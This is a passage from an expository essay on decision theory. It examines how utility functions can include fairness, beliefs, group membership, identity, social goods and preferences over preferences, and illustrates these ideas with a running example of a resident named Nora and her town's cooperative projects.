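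Nora may feel the same way about getting 9 while the other nine contribute. She may be ashamed if she held back on purpose, but she has no reason to be if she offered her 5 and the organiser lost it and later returned it, even though her money and the level of cooperation are the same in both cases. She might also prefer full cooperation out of goodwill to full cooperation under threat. A utility function defined on comprehensive outcomes can include all these differences.

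A person who cares about process can look inconsistent if we describe outcomes too coarsely. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss another of Sen's examples, in which a polite guest always takes the second-largest piece of cake. She takes the medium piece when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. No ranking of the pieces alone can produce both choices, because removing the large piece, which she wouldn't have taken, changes her choice. The conflict disappears if we describe the medium piece as "second-largest" in the first case and "largest" in the second.

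### How finely to divide outcomes

Broome saw a danger in this remedy. His example, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs, is a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences run in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would look cowardly, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore distinguishes two outcomes and ranks them like this, from best to worst:

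1. Home when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home when the alternative was mountaineering

This removes the circle, but the same device would remove any other. When Nora's choices among her three leases formed a circle, she could have said that Northfield with Eastfield on offer was a different outcome from Northfield with Westfield on offer. If people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity no longer rules anything out. Postlewaite objected that free-form tastes allow no predictions. Broome objects that they also make it impossible to use the axioms to condemn any pattern of choice as irrational.

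Broome directed the argument at the Humean view that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. To keep consistency from becoming an empty demand, he proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we may distinguish outcomes however we like, but a rational person must then be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. Humeans can accept neither rule, because both limit which preferences are rational.

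Nora's distinctions would probably pass Broome's test. It seems reasonable to prefer help given willingly to help given under threat, and unreasonable to care whether the tenth contributor signed in blue ink or black. But someone has to judge which preferences are reasonable, and the four axioms provide no guidance on that.

James Dreier objected that a good reason for a distinction may not be the person's own reason. Cowardice could justify Maurice's preferences, but if he never thought about cowardice and hadn't noticed the circle, his preferences are still irrational. Dreier would instead ask Maurice whether he really prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering. Mamou replies that this test is too narrow. A woman with the same circular preferences might dislike just one outcome, going to Rome when she could have stayed at home, because it makes her homesick.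 Her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's, yet she may well answer no to Dreier's question.

Baccelli and Mongin think actual preferences are the better guide of the two, though hard to discover. They also object that redescription rescues the axioms only trivially. Once "second-largest" and "largest" are separate options, the guest's two choices have no options in common, so the consistency condition no longer applies to them. The new description doesn't explain why she took the smaller piece. Their main objection is that redescriptions tend to be cut off from the rest of decision theory, so they test each one by developing it with the theory's existing tools. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on their paper, would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the restrictions on the utility function.

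In the ten-person game, such restrictions greatly narrow the preferences Nora could have. If she may assign any number to each of the 1,024 profiles, almost any preference is possible, including a wish that Sam contribute and Omar not. If only her own act and the number of other contributors may matter, she has 20 numbers to choose. If her utility must be money plus βc, she chooses only β. Each restriction excludes preferences that a person could have, so each could turn out to be wrong about her. The danger Broome described comes from leaving out such restrictions, and it isn't an objection to comprehensive outcomes themselves.

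### Rules as consequences

The strength of a rule is a natural thing to add to an outcome. Suppose Nora's town has a rule that everyone turns out to mend the sea wall. Her turning out may help keep the rule in force, and that effect is a consequence of her act. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) considers adding such a "rule consequence" to each player's utility function. The rule becomes stronger as more people conform, and in a repeated game people can judge its strength by how many followed it in the past.

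Hammond doubts that this achieves much by itself. In a large population, each person has a negligible effect on the share who conform, so defecting may remain the dominant choice. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium if the payoff from conforming jumps when everybody conforms, as it did with the all-or-nothing bonus. Hammond also observes that such changes only produce a different payoff function, which depends on one's own act and the share who cooperate. Nora's utility can therefore include a rule without any new kind of theory, but the free-rider problem remains.

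Valuing complete conformity may also be a mistake. Hammond gives the example of voting, where it is rarely best for everyone to take part because, beyond some point, the burden of another vote outweighs its benefit. Suppose it would be best for 60% of the town to turn out for the sea wall. Half the residents care about reaching this figure, and each of the others turns out with a probability of 40%. Those who care should then each turn out with a probability of 80%, which brings the average to 60%. If only a quarter of the residents care, the average reaches just 55% even when all of them turn out. They therefore have to estimate how many people are like them and what everybody else will do, which is much harder than following a simple rule. Someone could avoid these estimates by following the rule against her own ranking of outcomes, but a theory of what she values would not then explain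 her choice.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Nora may also care what people expect of her. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a theory of such concerns in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). In a psychological game, a player's payoff depends on what everybody does and believes, including what they believe about one another's beliefs. In equilibrium, all beliefs are correct, and no player can gain by changing strategy while beliefs stay fixed.

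Suppose each of the ten players feels guilty about disappointing the others. A player who doesn't contribute suffers a loss of 6q, where q is the probability the others assigned to that player contributing. Contributing still brings a net loss of 4. So Nora contributes if 6q is more than 4, which means the others thought she was more than two-thirds likely to contribute.

All 1,024 profiles are equilibria, including those where everybody contributes and where nobody does, because people contribute when holding back would surely disappoint others (q = 1) and hold back when nobody expects them to contribute (q = 0). With material payoffs alone, the game had only one equilibrium.

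Including beliefs in outcomes is a more serious departure from ordinary game theory than including choices. If Nora holds back while the other nine contribute, she gets 9 in money either way, but her utility is 3 if they were counting on her and 9 if they weren't. Describing her utility therefore takes a number for each combination of a profile and a set of beliefs, not just one for each profile. Given both the profile and the beliefs, her utility is as definite as before.

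### Rabin's model of fairness

Matthew Rabin used this theory to model reciprocity in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). He assumed that people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, and that kindness depends on intentions. Nora judges Sam's intentions from what she thinks he will do and what she thinks he expects her to do.

To measure Nora's kindness to Sam, Rabin takes what she expects him to do and looks at the payoffs she could then give him. He compares what she actually gives him with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest of these, leaving out wasteful outcomes when he finds the midpoint, and divides the difference by the full range. He measures Sam's kindness to her in the same way, from her beliefs. Her utility is

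material payoff + s(1 + n)

where s is Sam's kindness to her as she sees it and n is her kindness to him. If s is positive, she gains by being kind. If it is negative, she gains by being unkind.

In the two-person prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets $5 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $7 and the cooperator gets $1. Suppose each dollar adds 0.2 to a player's material payoff. If Nora expects Sam to cooperate, she can give him $5 by cooperating or $1 by defecting. The midpoint is $3 and the range is $4, so her kindness is ½ if she cooperates and −½ if she defects. These values are the same if she expects him to defect, and Sam's kindness to her works the same way.

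| What both players expect | Nora's utility if she cooperates | Nora's utility if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.00 + ½ × 1½ = 1.75 | 1.40 + ½ × ½ = 1.65 |
| Both defect | 0.20 − ½ × 1½ = −0.55 | 0.40 − ½ × ½ = 0.15 |

She cooperates if they expect cooperation and defects if they expect defection. Sam has the same utilities, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, although defecting always earns more money.

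The result depends on the stakes. Defecting against a cooperator gains Nora $2 but lowers her fairness term by ½, so she cooperates only if a dollar adds no more than 0.25 to her utility. If a dollar added 1, her utility would be 5.75 if she cooperated and 7.25 if she defected. Rabin intended his model to work this way, since people seem more willing to act on fairness when it costs them little.

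If Sam had been forced to cooperate, his cooperation would show no kindness, so s would be zero. Nora would compare 1.00 with 1.40 and defect. Joint cooperation would involve the same acts and the same money as before, but she would value it at 1.00 instead of 1.75 because Sam had no alternative. Neither the Fehr–Schmidt function nor the βc function can represent this difference. Rabin's utility function needs what Sen calls comprehensive outcomes, which include the options that Sam turned down.

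In this game, however, Sam's kindness depends only on whether he cooperates, not on what he expects Nora to do. We could therefore treat the four utilities in the table as the payoffs of an ordinary assurance game. Beliefs about beliefs do matter in other games, such as the one with guilt.

### Which standard results fail

An ordinary utility maximiser never needs to choose at random, since if a random choice is best for her, some definite choice is just as good. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti show that this can fail when payoffs depend on beliefs. In their example, a woman will send a man either flowers or chocolates, and she enjoys surprising him. Whichever gift he expected, she would send the other. The only equilibrium is for her to choose each gift with equal probability, even though she is the only person with a decision to make.

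Backward induction, the usual method for solving a game in which players move in turn, also fails. We first work out what the last player will do, then what the player before will do given that, and so on back to the start. If Nora moves last in the ten-person game and cares only about money, we can say at once that she will hold back. If she also feels guilt, she will contribute when the others were counting on her, but we can't know whether they were until we have solved the rest of the game.

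If payoffs change continuously with beliefs, a psychological game still always has an equilibrium. It also has subgame perfect and sequential equilibria, which remain credible at every stage of play. A stricter refinement, "perfect" equilibrium, may not exist. A coherent theory of games can therefore include wants that depend on beliefs, though some familiar shortcuts no longer work.

### Preferences over strategies

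Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel's *Tit for Tat* (2007) keeps much of the ordinary theory. Each player has the usual preferences over outcomes and also has preferences over his or her own strategies. The preferences over strategies may depend on the strategy profile that the players expect, and the axioms apply with that profile held fixed. Nora's preferences over her strategies, including random ones, must satisfy the same conditions as von Neumann and Morgenstern's preferences over lotteries. If two strategies leave everyone else equally well off, she must prefer the one with the better outcome for her.

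If Sam is the only other player, it follows that Nora chooses as if to maximise

her utility from outcomes + w × Sam's utility from outcomes

where the weight w depends on the expected profile. In the Charness–Rabin function, the weight depended mainly on who was ahead. Here it can depend on how people are expected to behave, so Nora can repay kindness with kindness and meanness with meanness.

In the same prisoner's dilemma, when she expects both players to cooperate, she is willing to cooperate if 5 + 5w is at least 7 + w, which requires a weight of at least 0.5. When she expects both to defect, she is willing to defect if 2 + 2w is at least 1 + 7w, which requires a weight of at most 0.2. Rabin's model fits this form. With the numbers in the table, it amounts to a weight of 0.625 when both expect cooperation and −0.5 when both expect defection.

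The axioms restrict choice, even though they don't determine how the weight changes from one expected profile to another. Suppose that Sam is expected to cooperate and Nora has three options. Cooperating gives them $5 each, defecting gives her $7 and him $1, and the third option gives her $5.50 and him $3. A coin toss between cooperating and defecting would give her $6 and him $3 on average. No weight, positive or negative, makes the third option best, so anyone who chose it would violate the axioms, even though it might look like a compromise between the other two.

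We can't tell from these preferences how much Nora wants other people to cooperate. If we add 30c to her utility, where c is the level of cooperation in the expected profile, her ranking of her strategies stays the same, because c doesn't depend on which strategy she is considering. We can learn from her preferences over strategies how she would respond to cooperative neighbours, but we need her ranking of whole profiles, or of towns, to learn how much she would give up to have such neighbours.

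## Preferences over groups and social structures

So far, a town has entered Nora's utility function only as the share of its residents who join in common work. But two towns with the same share may contain quite different people, and she could instead rank the groups of people who live in them. In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Greenberg and Dreze (1980) gave each person a utility function with two arguments, a bundle of goods to consume and the group they belong to.

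This function allows people to trade money against company. Suppose Nora and Sam run a café that earns 10, which they split equally, and Sam dislikes having a partner as much as losing 3. Nora's utility is 5 and Sam's is 2. Alone, Nora would earn 12 and Sam would earn nothing, so he prefers to stay. But if they separate and she pays him 5, their utilities rise to 7 and 5. Greenberg and Dreze found that payments between separate groups may be necessary to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, and that only quite restrictive assumptions rule this out.

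### Three rankings and no stable division

In the simplest models, called hedonic games, people care only about who is in their own group. If there are ten people, including Nora, she could belong to 512 groups, counting the one in which she is alone. In principle she could rank them all just as she would rank towns, though it would be tedious.

Suppose there are three players. Player 1 wants to learn carpentry from player 2, who wants to learn masonry from player 3, who wants to learn bookkeeping from player 1. Each would rather be paired with either of the others than be alone, but would rather be alone than in a group of all three.

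| Player | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2} | {1,3} | Alone | All three together |
| 2 | {2,3} | {1,2} | Alone | All three together |
| 3 | {1,3} | {2,3} | Alone | All three together |

Each ranking is complete and transitive, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it. Yet some pair would upset every possible division of the players:

- If 1 and 2 are together, 2 and 3 would both rather form a pair.
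- If 2 and 3 are together, 1 and 3 would both rather form a pair.
- If 1 and 3 are together, 1 and 2 would both rather form a pair.
- If all three are together, or all three are alone, any two would rather form a pair.

A division is core-stable if no set of players would all rather leave their groups and form a new one together. No division of these three players is core-stable.

The circle resembles the money pump in that a broker who charged each new pair a small fee could bring the players back to where they began with less money. But the victim of a money pump approves of every trade, whereas each change here pleases two players and harms the third. When player 2 leaves for player 3, player 1 falls from the best option to the third without having chosen anything. Since two of the three players would vote for each change, this is a case of the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet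 described in the eighteenth century, in which the majority's preferences run in a circle although no member's do. We therefore can't infer from a group's instability that any of its members has incoherent preferences.

### Conditions for stability

Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, give two conditions that each guarantee a core-stable division. One, the top-coalition property, requires every set of players to contain a group that all its members like at least as much as any other group they could form within that set. We let that group form, find another such group among the remaining players, and repeat until everyone has a place. Nobody in the first group can do better. Anyone in a later group could do better only with someone from an earlier group, who has no reason to leave.

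The three players fail this test because {1,2} is player 1's favourite group but not player 2's. If player 2 preferred {1,2} to {2,3}, players 1 and 2 would stay together and player 3 would be alone.

The property always holds if everyone scores groups the same way. Suppose four residents have attended 90%, 80%, 40% and 20% of past workdays, they must work in pairs, and all of them judge a pair by its average attendance. The two with the best records pair up, leaving the other two with each other. This division is stable, but it isn't what someone hoping for a cooperative town would want.

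Stability can also depend on how members share what they produce. *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation* (2012) describes the general form of the sharing rules that lead to stability. For example, suppose the three players care only about money and any pair earns 10, while a player alone earns 1 and the group of three earns nothing. If player 1 takes 6 of the 10 in {1,2}, player 2 takes 6 in {2,3} and player 3 takes 6 in {1,3}, they have the rankings in the table. If pairs split the money equally, everyone in a pair gets 5 and can't do better, so any pairing is stable.

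Nash stability, another kind of stability, requires that no one want to move alone to another group, whether or not that group would welcome them. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) shows that a Nash-stable division always exists if each player's utility is the sum of the values they put on the other members, and any two players value each other equally. The total value of all pairs of people who are in the same group then serves as a potential function. If Nora gains 3 by moving, the total also rises by 3, because only the pairs that include her change. A division with the highest total is therefore Nash-stable. A larger group may still want to leave together, and Sönmez and colleagues show that additive utilities don't guarantee a core-stable division even with further strong assumptions.

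### Caring how friends fare in the group

Players may also care whether their friends like the group. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Rothe and Schlotter, 2025) studies a model in which each player first scores a group. Each friend in the group adds n points, where n is the number of players in the game, and each other member subtracts 1. Players also consider the average or lowest score given by their friends in the group. They may use their friends' scores only to break ties, put them ahead of their own, or weigh them equally with their own.

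One of the paper's examples has five players, whom we can imagine as housemates. Nora is friends with Bea, Carl and Ed. Bea and Carl are friends with everyone except Ed, whose only friend is Nora.

| Player | Score with all five together | Score if Ed is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Alan | 8 | 9 |
| Bea | 14 | 15 |
| Carl | 14 | 15 |
| Nora | 14 | 9 |
| Ed | 2 | 0 |

Suppose each person's utility is the lowest score among themselves and their friends in the house. Nora's utility is 2 with Ed there, because that is his score, and 9 without him. So she agrees to leave him out, though she loses a friend and he loses his only friend. The other three agree too, because their utilities rise from 8 to 9. If each person's utility were the average of those scores instead, Bea and Carl would refuse, because their utilities would fall from 12.5 to 12.

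Nora's ranking is coherent, but it is a strange form of altruism, because Ed's unhappiness stops counting as soon as he leaves. Related models avoid this by counting friends' happiness wherever they end up. Nora would then compare Ed's 2 in the house with his 0 outside it, and keep him.

Rothe and Schlotter prove that checking whether a division is core-stable is coNP-complete in the four versions of the model that earlier papers had left open. It is easy to confirm that a given group would rather leave, but no known method finds such a group quickly in every large game. Thirty people could form more than a billion groups. A town may therefore be unstable without anyone being able to tell, even if all its residents know how they rank the groups.

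### Social capital

Other models keep an ordinary utility function and add a variable for people's social surroundings. In *Social Economics* (2000), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy write it as

U = U(x, y; S)

where x and y are goods or activities and S is "social capital", which measures the influence of other people's choices. They usually assume that a higher S makes x more attractive at the margin. Suppose x is working on the sea wall, S is the share of Nora's neighbours who worked on it last year, and working is worth 8S to her. If it also costs her 4 on balance, she works when more than half of them did. With βc, her neighbours' conduct made her better off without changing what her own contribution was worth to her. With S, it can change her decision.

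Robison and Hanson, in *Social Capital and Economic Cooperation* (1995), use the same term for relationships between particular people. Their function for person i is

Uᵢ = u[Kᵢᵢ(x)πᵢ(x), Σ Kᵢⱼ(x)πⱼ(x)]

where x is what person i does, π is income or another measure of well-being, and the sum runs over the other people. The coefficient Kᵢⱼ measures how much j's well-being affects i's. It is positive for sympathy, negative for antipathy and zero for indifference. Kᵢᵢ measures how far people live up to their own values, so Nora might turn down dishonest money because it would lower her opinion of herself.

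With Kᵢᵢ at 1 and the other coefficients fixed, this is the familiar weighted sum of incomes. Suppose Nora and a partner share the proceeds of a joint project equally. Moving an hour from her own work to the project costs her 7 and earns the project 10. She and her partner each receive 5 of that, so she moves the hour if 5 + 5K is more than 7, which requires K above 0.4. Robison and Hanson prove that total income rises when both partners' coefficients rise, at least until the coefficients reach 1.

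They also let people invest in K. Gifts and favours build relationships, which may weaken with time or use. For instance, a graduate may give to her old college because giving strengthens her attachment to it, even though her gift hardly changes its income.

This extension creates a problem that doesn't arise with fixed coefficients. If the college's income is 1,000 and K rises from 0.10 to 0.11, her utility rises by 10. If its income were 100,000, the same increase in K would add 1,000, so she would do best to care more about rich colleges. If π were instead the college's income minus its needs, and its income fell short, raising K would lower her utility. Moving the zero of π is harmless while K is fixed, because it changes all her utilities by the same amount, but it matters once she can choose K.

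Robison and Hanson tested the model by surveying senior agriculture students at Michigan State University, whose grades combined individual exams with team projects. The students said how they would divide their time between the two if their teammate were a friend, a stranger or an obnoxious cheat. They already knew how much time the teammate would give to the project, and a table listed the points each choice would earn both of them. Students rarely picked the division that earned them the most points.

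To measure the relationships, Robison and Hanson asked for the lowest price at which each student would sell the teammate a used computer worth $600. They then estimated

points given up = 1.21 + K × partner's points gained

K = 0.14 + 0.00073d + 0.025m

where d is the discount or premium on the computer and m is how far ahead of the partner a student who maximised his or her own points would be. The points are per unit of time moved. All the estimates were statistically significant, with t-statistics of 3.57 for d and 25.31 for m, and the equation accounted for 87% of the variation.

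If d is a discount in dollars, a $100 discount on the computer is associated with a 0.07 increase in K, about the same as a lead that is three points larger. So relationships seem to matter, but the statistical evidence is stronger for the lead in points, and a Charness–Rabin player would also respond to that lead regardless of who the partner was. The teammates were also imaginary, and selling a computer cheaply is itself generous, so the survey partly used one kind of hypothetical generosity to predict another.

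### Identity

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, proposed a utility function that includes a person's sense of self. In words, it is

U = U(own acts, others' acts, I)

I = I(own acts, others' acts; categories, characteristics, prescriptions)

*I* is the person's identity, or self-image. The categories are the social groups in which she places herself and others, such as "woman" or "local". The prescriptions are norms for how people in each category should behave. *I* falls when she acts against the prescriptions for her category, and it may also fall when other people act against theirs. As Akerlof says in *Adding Social Norms to the Usual Methodology Mix*, people have strong views about what their friends and relatives should do, and economists' utility functions usually leave these views out.

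Suppose the ten players see themselves as harbour folk, who are supposed to contribute. Nora loses 3 if she doesn't contribute and 0.5 for each of the others who doesn't. She still holds back, because contributing costs her 4 on balance and saves her only 3. But she would pay up to 1.50 to get a neighbour to contribute, since she would gain 1 from the project and avoid losing 0.5. If her loss from not contributing were above 4, she would contribute whatever the others did, as she would with a large enough warm glow. Unlike a simple warm glow, this loss should depend on what custom prescribes. If custom excused newcomers, for example, a newcomer who held back would lose nothing. An economist can ask residents about the custom before seeing who contributes, which makes the identity term easier to test.

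Akerlof and Kranton think that choosing an identity may be the most important economic decision people make, but it is hard to say which utility function should guide it. If nobody contributes, Nora's utility is −7.5, while someone who doesn't identify with the harbour gets 0. She might seem to gain 7.5 by giving up the identity, but as one of the harbour folk, she may be horrified to become someone who doesn't care about the wall. *Akerlof and Kranton on Identity in Economics* (2004) criticises treating identity as an argument of the utility function. The objection is strongest here, because the function assumes a self-image, so she can't use it alone to choose one.

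### Irreducibly social goods

Social capital and identity both enter the utility function through their effects on one person. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990) that the value of some goods can't be broken down into effects on individuals. A sea wall is public only because building one wall is cheaper than protecting every house. If each household had equally good defences of its own, nobody would miss the wall. But a custom among residents of speaking frankly to one another as equals couldn't be supplied to each of them separately. It exists only in what they do together and in their common understanding of what they are doing.

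One could object that a thing may need many people in order to exist and yet be valuable only because it benefits each of them. A conversation takes two people, but perhaps its value is just what it gives one plus what it gives the other. Taylor answers that for some goods we can't describe the benefit to each person without mentioning the shared good. Nora enjoys being on frank terms with her neighbours through the custom, which requires everyone involved to recognise those terms as valuable. This answer seems right about friendship and some customs, but it is less convincing for a language, since much of its value to each speaker is that it helps them get things done.

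Even if Taylor is right, Nora can have a utility function that includes the custom. He was arguing against welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how much utility each individual has in it. His argument against dividing a good into individual benefits doesn't apply to a function that only ranks alternatives. Nora may prefer that the custom survive after her death, when she can't benefit from it, and we can assign a higher number to the future in which it survives.

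Taylor's argument causes more trouble for a planner who tries to value the custom by adding up what it is worth to each resident. Residents who state how much they would pay to keep it may be pricing their own enjoyment, everyone's enjoyment, or the custom itself, and the sum would mix these together. A deeper disagreement is about whether the custom would still be good if every resident came to prefer a town without it. A theory of preferences can represent the fact that nobody wants the custom any more, but not the claim that the residents have lost something valuable.

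### Preferences that a social structure forms

Living in a town might change its residents so that they no longer want one of its customs. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the institutions or circumstances that a model is meant to explain. In *Socially Endogenous Modifications of Utility Functions*, Smith (2000) reports Samuel Bowles's 1998 argument that people show different preferences in impersonal markets than in more personal, non-market settings.

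Smith's own example is concern for the environment. Membership of the National Parks and Conservation Association rose from 23,000 to over 500,000 in seventeen years. He argues that changes in prices and incomes can't fully explain such growth, so people's utility functions must have changed. But he leaves out the possibility that their beliefs changed. Someone who has always cared about birds will behave differently once she learns that a pesticide kills them, even if her utility function stays the same. Smith attributes much of the change to new knowledge about the environment, which fits this explanation at least as well as his own.

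It is also hard to tell whether an institution changes people or attracts a certain kind of person. Robison and Hanson cite an experiment in which economics students put an average of 20% of their money into a public account, while other participants put in 49%. Studying economics may make people selfish, or selfish people may be more likely to study it. Economics students may not even be more selfish. When researchers dropped stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, 56% of those left in economics classrooms were returned with the money, compared with 31% in history, psychology and business classrooms.

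Suppose, however, that towns do form their residents' preferences. Everyone's utility is yearly income plus β times the share of residents who join in common work, but β is 5,000 for people who grow up in Northfield and 40,000 for those who grow up in Eastfield.

| | Northfield | Eastfield |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Residents who join in common work | 20% | 70% |
| Utility for someone raised in Northfield | 61,000 | 53,500 |
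| Utility for someone raised in Eastfield | 68,000 | 78,000 |

People raised in each town prefer that town. Their rankings are as coherent as any others, because the axioms restrict how a person's preferences fit together, not where they came from. The two groups also agree about the facts. Eastfield offers 10,000 less income and fifty percentage points more cooperation, so anyone whose β is above 20,000 prefers it.

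To say which town is better overall, we would need a β that neither town had influenced, and it isn't clear where to find one. Someone from Westfield would have a β shaped by Westfield. People who have lived in both towns know more, but those who moved may already have been unusual, and their early years may still affect how they judge the town they moved to. A vote would favour the larger town only because it had raised more voters. We can't settle the question by comparing 78,000 with 61,000 either, because the two numbers come from different people's utility functions, which have no common scale.

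Nora faces this difficulty when she decides where to bring up her daughter. If she goes by what her daughter will prefer as an adult, either town is acceptable, because her daughter will prefer whichever one she grew up in. Nora can go by her own ranking, in which β is 40,000, and choose Eastfield, but if she chose Northfield, her daughter would grow up to be glad of it. She could also ask which β it would be better for her daughter to have, but then she would be ranking preferences instead of towns.

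## Preferences over preferences

Nora was ranking preferences when she asked which β her daughter ought to have. People also rank their own. Suppose an aunt leaves Nora 1,000 and her brother Leo nothing. Nora would rather keep the money than give Leo half of it, but she wishes she preferred to share.

Nora prefers keeping to sharing, but she would prefer to have the opposite preference. These two wants don't contradict each other, because the first ranks outcomes and the second ranks preference orderings. She would contradict herself only if she ranked the same pair both ways.

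Nora wishes she preferred to give. This differs from wanting Leo to have 500, which she could satisfy by writing him a cheque. It also differs from wanting people to think her generous, an ordinary want that a generous character would be one means of satisfying. People have such wishes about others too. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) begins with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't tell him to do them, and she answers that he should want to. Nora may similarly hope for neighbours who want to mend the sea wall, and she can't tell whether they do from the share who turn up.

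### Four versions of the idea

In 1955 Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which guide everyday choices, from ethical preferences, which the person has when considering everybody's interests impartially. One way to be impartial is to imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected. If Nora's and Leo's utilities are the square roots of what they receive, the expected utility is about 15.8 (half of √1,000) if Nora keeps the money and about 22.4 (√500) if she shares it. Her ethical preference is therefore to share, whatever her subjective preference may be. *Amartya Sen's commitments* reports that Sen considered the distinction an advance, but objected that it provides no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. Both orderings rank outcomes, so neither is a preference over preferences.

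In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, certain other desires. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2024) points out that Frankfurt also allowed for people who want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, Nora might want to feel a generous impulse and still keep the 1,000.

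According to Ji, Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) gave the first formal illustration of preferences over preferences. In its example, a heavy smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to prefer abstaining. Jeffrey's general theory, in which people rank propositions, can represent this second preference because "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition.

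In 1974, Sen proposed ranking whole orderings of outcomes, and called such a ranking a meta-ranking. In *Rational Fools*, he argued that economists should replace the single preference ordering with a richer structure that includes meta-rankings. He developed the idea by applying it to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Sen's three orderings

In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, MacIntosh (1991) sets out Sen's 1974 argument in detail before disputing it. Two players each cooperate or defect, giving four outcomes, and Sen compares three ways a player might rank them.

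| Ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only I defect | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
| Assurance | Both cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect |

To find what Nora does under each ordering, we hold Sam's choice fixed and compare the two outcomes she could then bring about.

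- With the prisoner's dilemma ordering, defecting is dominant, so if Sam has the same ordering, both defect.
- With the assurance ordering, she prefers to cooperate if Sam does and to defect if he does. The Fehr–Schmidt utilities in the earlier two-person example gave her this ordering.
- With the other-regarding ordering, she prefers to cooperate whatever Sam does. If he has the same ordering, both cooperate.

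Sen thought that two players with assurance orderings would cooperate if each knew the other's ordering and knew that the other was rational. MacIntosh disagrees for cases where the players choose in secret. Nora then knows that Sam will cooperate if he expects her to, and that he knows the same about her, but neither yet has a reason to expect the other to cooperate. MacIntosh seems right, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium of an assurance game.

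Suppose Nora and Sam both really have the prisoner's dilemma ordering, because they care only about money. As before, each gets $5 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $7 and the cooperator gets $1. They could still choose as if they had one of the other orderings.

| Nora chooses as if her ordering were | Sam chooses as if his were | Nora gets | Sam gets |
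|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | $2 | $2 |
| Assurance | Assurance | $5 if they trust each other | $5 if they trust each other |
| Other-regarding | Other-regarding | $5 | $5 |
| Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma | $2 | $2 |
| Other-regarding | Prisoner's dilemma | $1 | $7 |

Two people who care only about money would each get $5 instead of $2 if both chose as if they had other-regarding orderings, or assurance orderings with enough trust. By their original orderings, this is their second-best outcome instead of their third-best. The last row shows the risk of choosing this way when the other person does not.

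### Ranking the orderings

Sen suggested that a morality could be a ranking of preference orderings. A natural version puts the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the prisoner's dilemma ordering last. Nora can accept this ranking even if her own ordering is the last one, just as she can wish she preferred sharing while she prefers to keep the money.

*Morality as Meta-Ranking*, a short note on Sen's proposal, treats a meta-ranking as a partial order, which may leave some orderings uncompared. This is realistic, because there are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, and few people have a view about most of them. The note also objects that Sen has defined a system of values, whereas a morality ranks rules of social behaviour. This is a reasonable objection to the word "morality", but it doesn't affect whether Nora can rank orderings.

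She could also rank the orderings by a standard other than morality, such as how much money each would earn her with a stranger who might well defect. Assurance could then come above other-regarding, because with it she would never end up with $1 against someone who is sure to defect.

As in the ten-person game, a bonus for unanimous cooperation can produce the assurance ordering. Here it does so if it is above 2. A warm glow above 6 produces the other-regarding ordering. The linear term βc can't produce the other-regarding ordering, however large β is. The level of cooperation is one half whether she or Sam is the lone cooperator, so the term adds the same amount to her utility in both cases, and she prefers to be the lone defector, who gets $6 more.

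But all these terms describe an ordering that Nora has, while a meta-ranking describes which ordering she would like to have. Suppose Nora and Omar both care only about money, but Nora wishes she cared about cooperation and Omar is content as he is. The same utility function represents both people's rankings of the four outcomes, and both defect. They may still behave differently when a choice would change their preferences. Nora might join a volunteer crew hoping she will come to enjoy the work, and Omar would not have that reason to join.

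### Folding the levels together

Jeffrey's example of the smoker suggests a way to do without a separate meta-ranking. If "I prefer sharing" is a proposition like any other, Nora can rank it in combination with what she does. The table gives her utilities for the four combinations of an act and a preference.

| | She would rather keep the money | She would rather share it |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps it | 6 | 2 |
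| She shares it | 4 | 10 |

The first column describes her as she is. She keeps the money because 6 is more than 4. She wishes to change because the best entry in the other column is 10, which is more than 6. A single, ordinary utility function therefore represents both her preference and her wish, if the alternatives include her own preferences.

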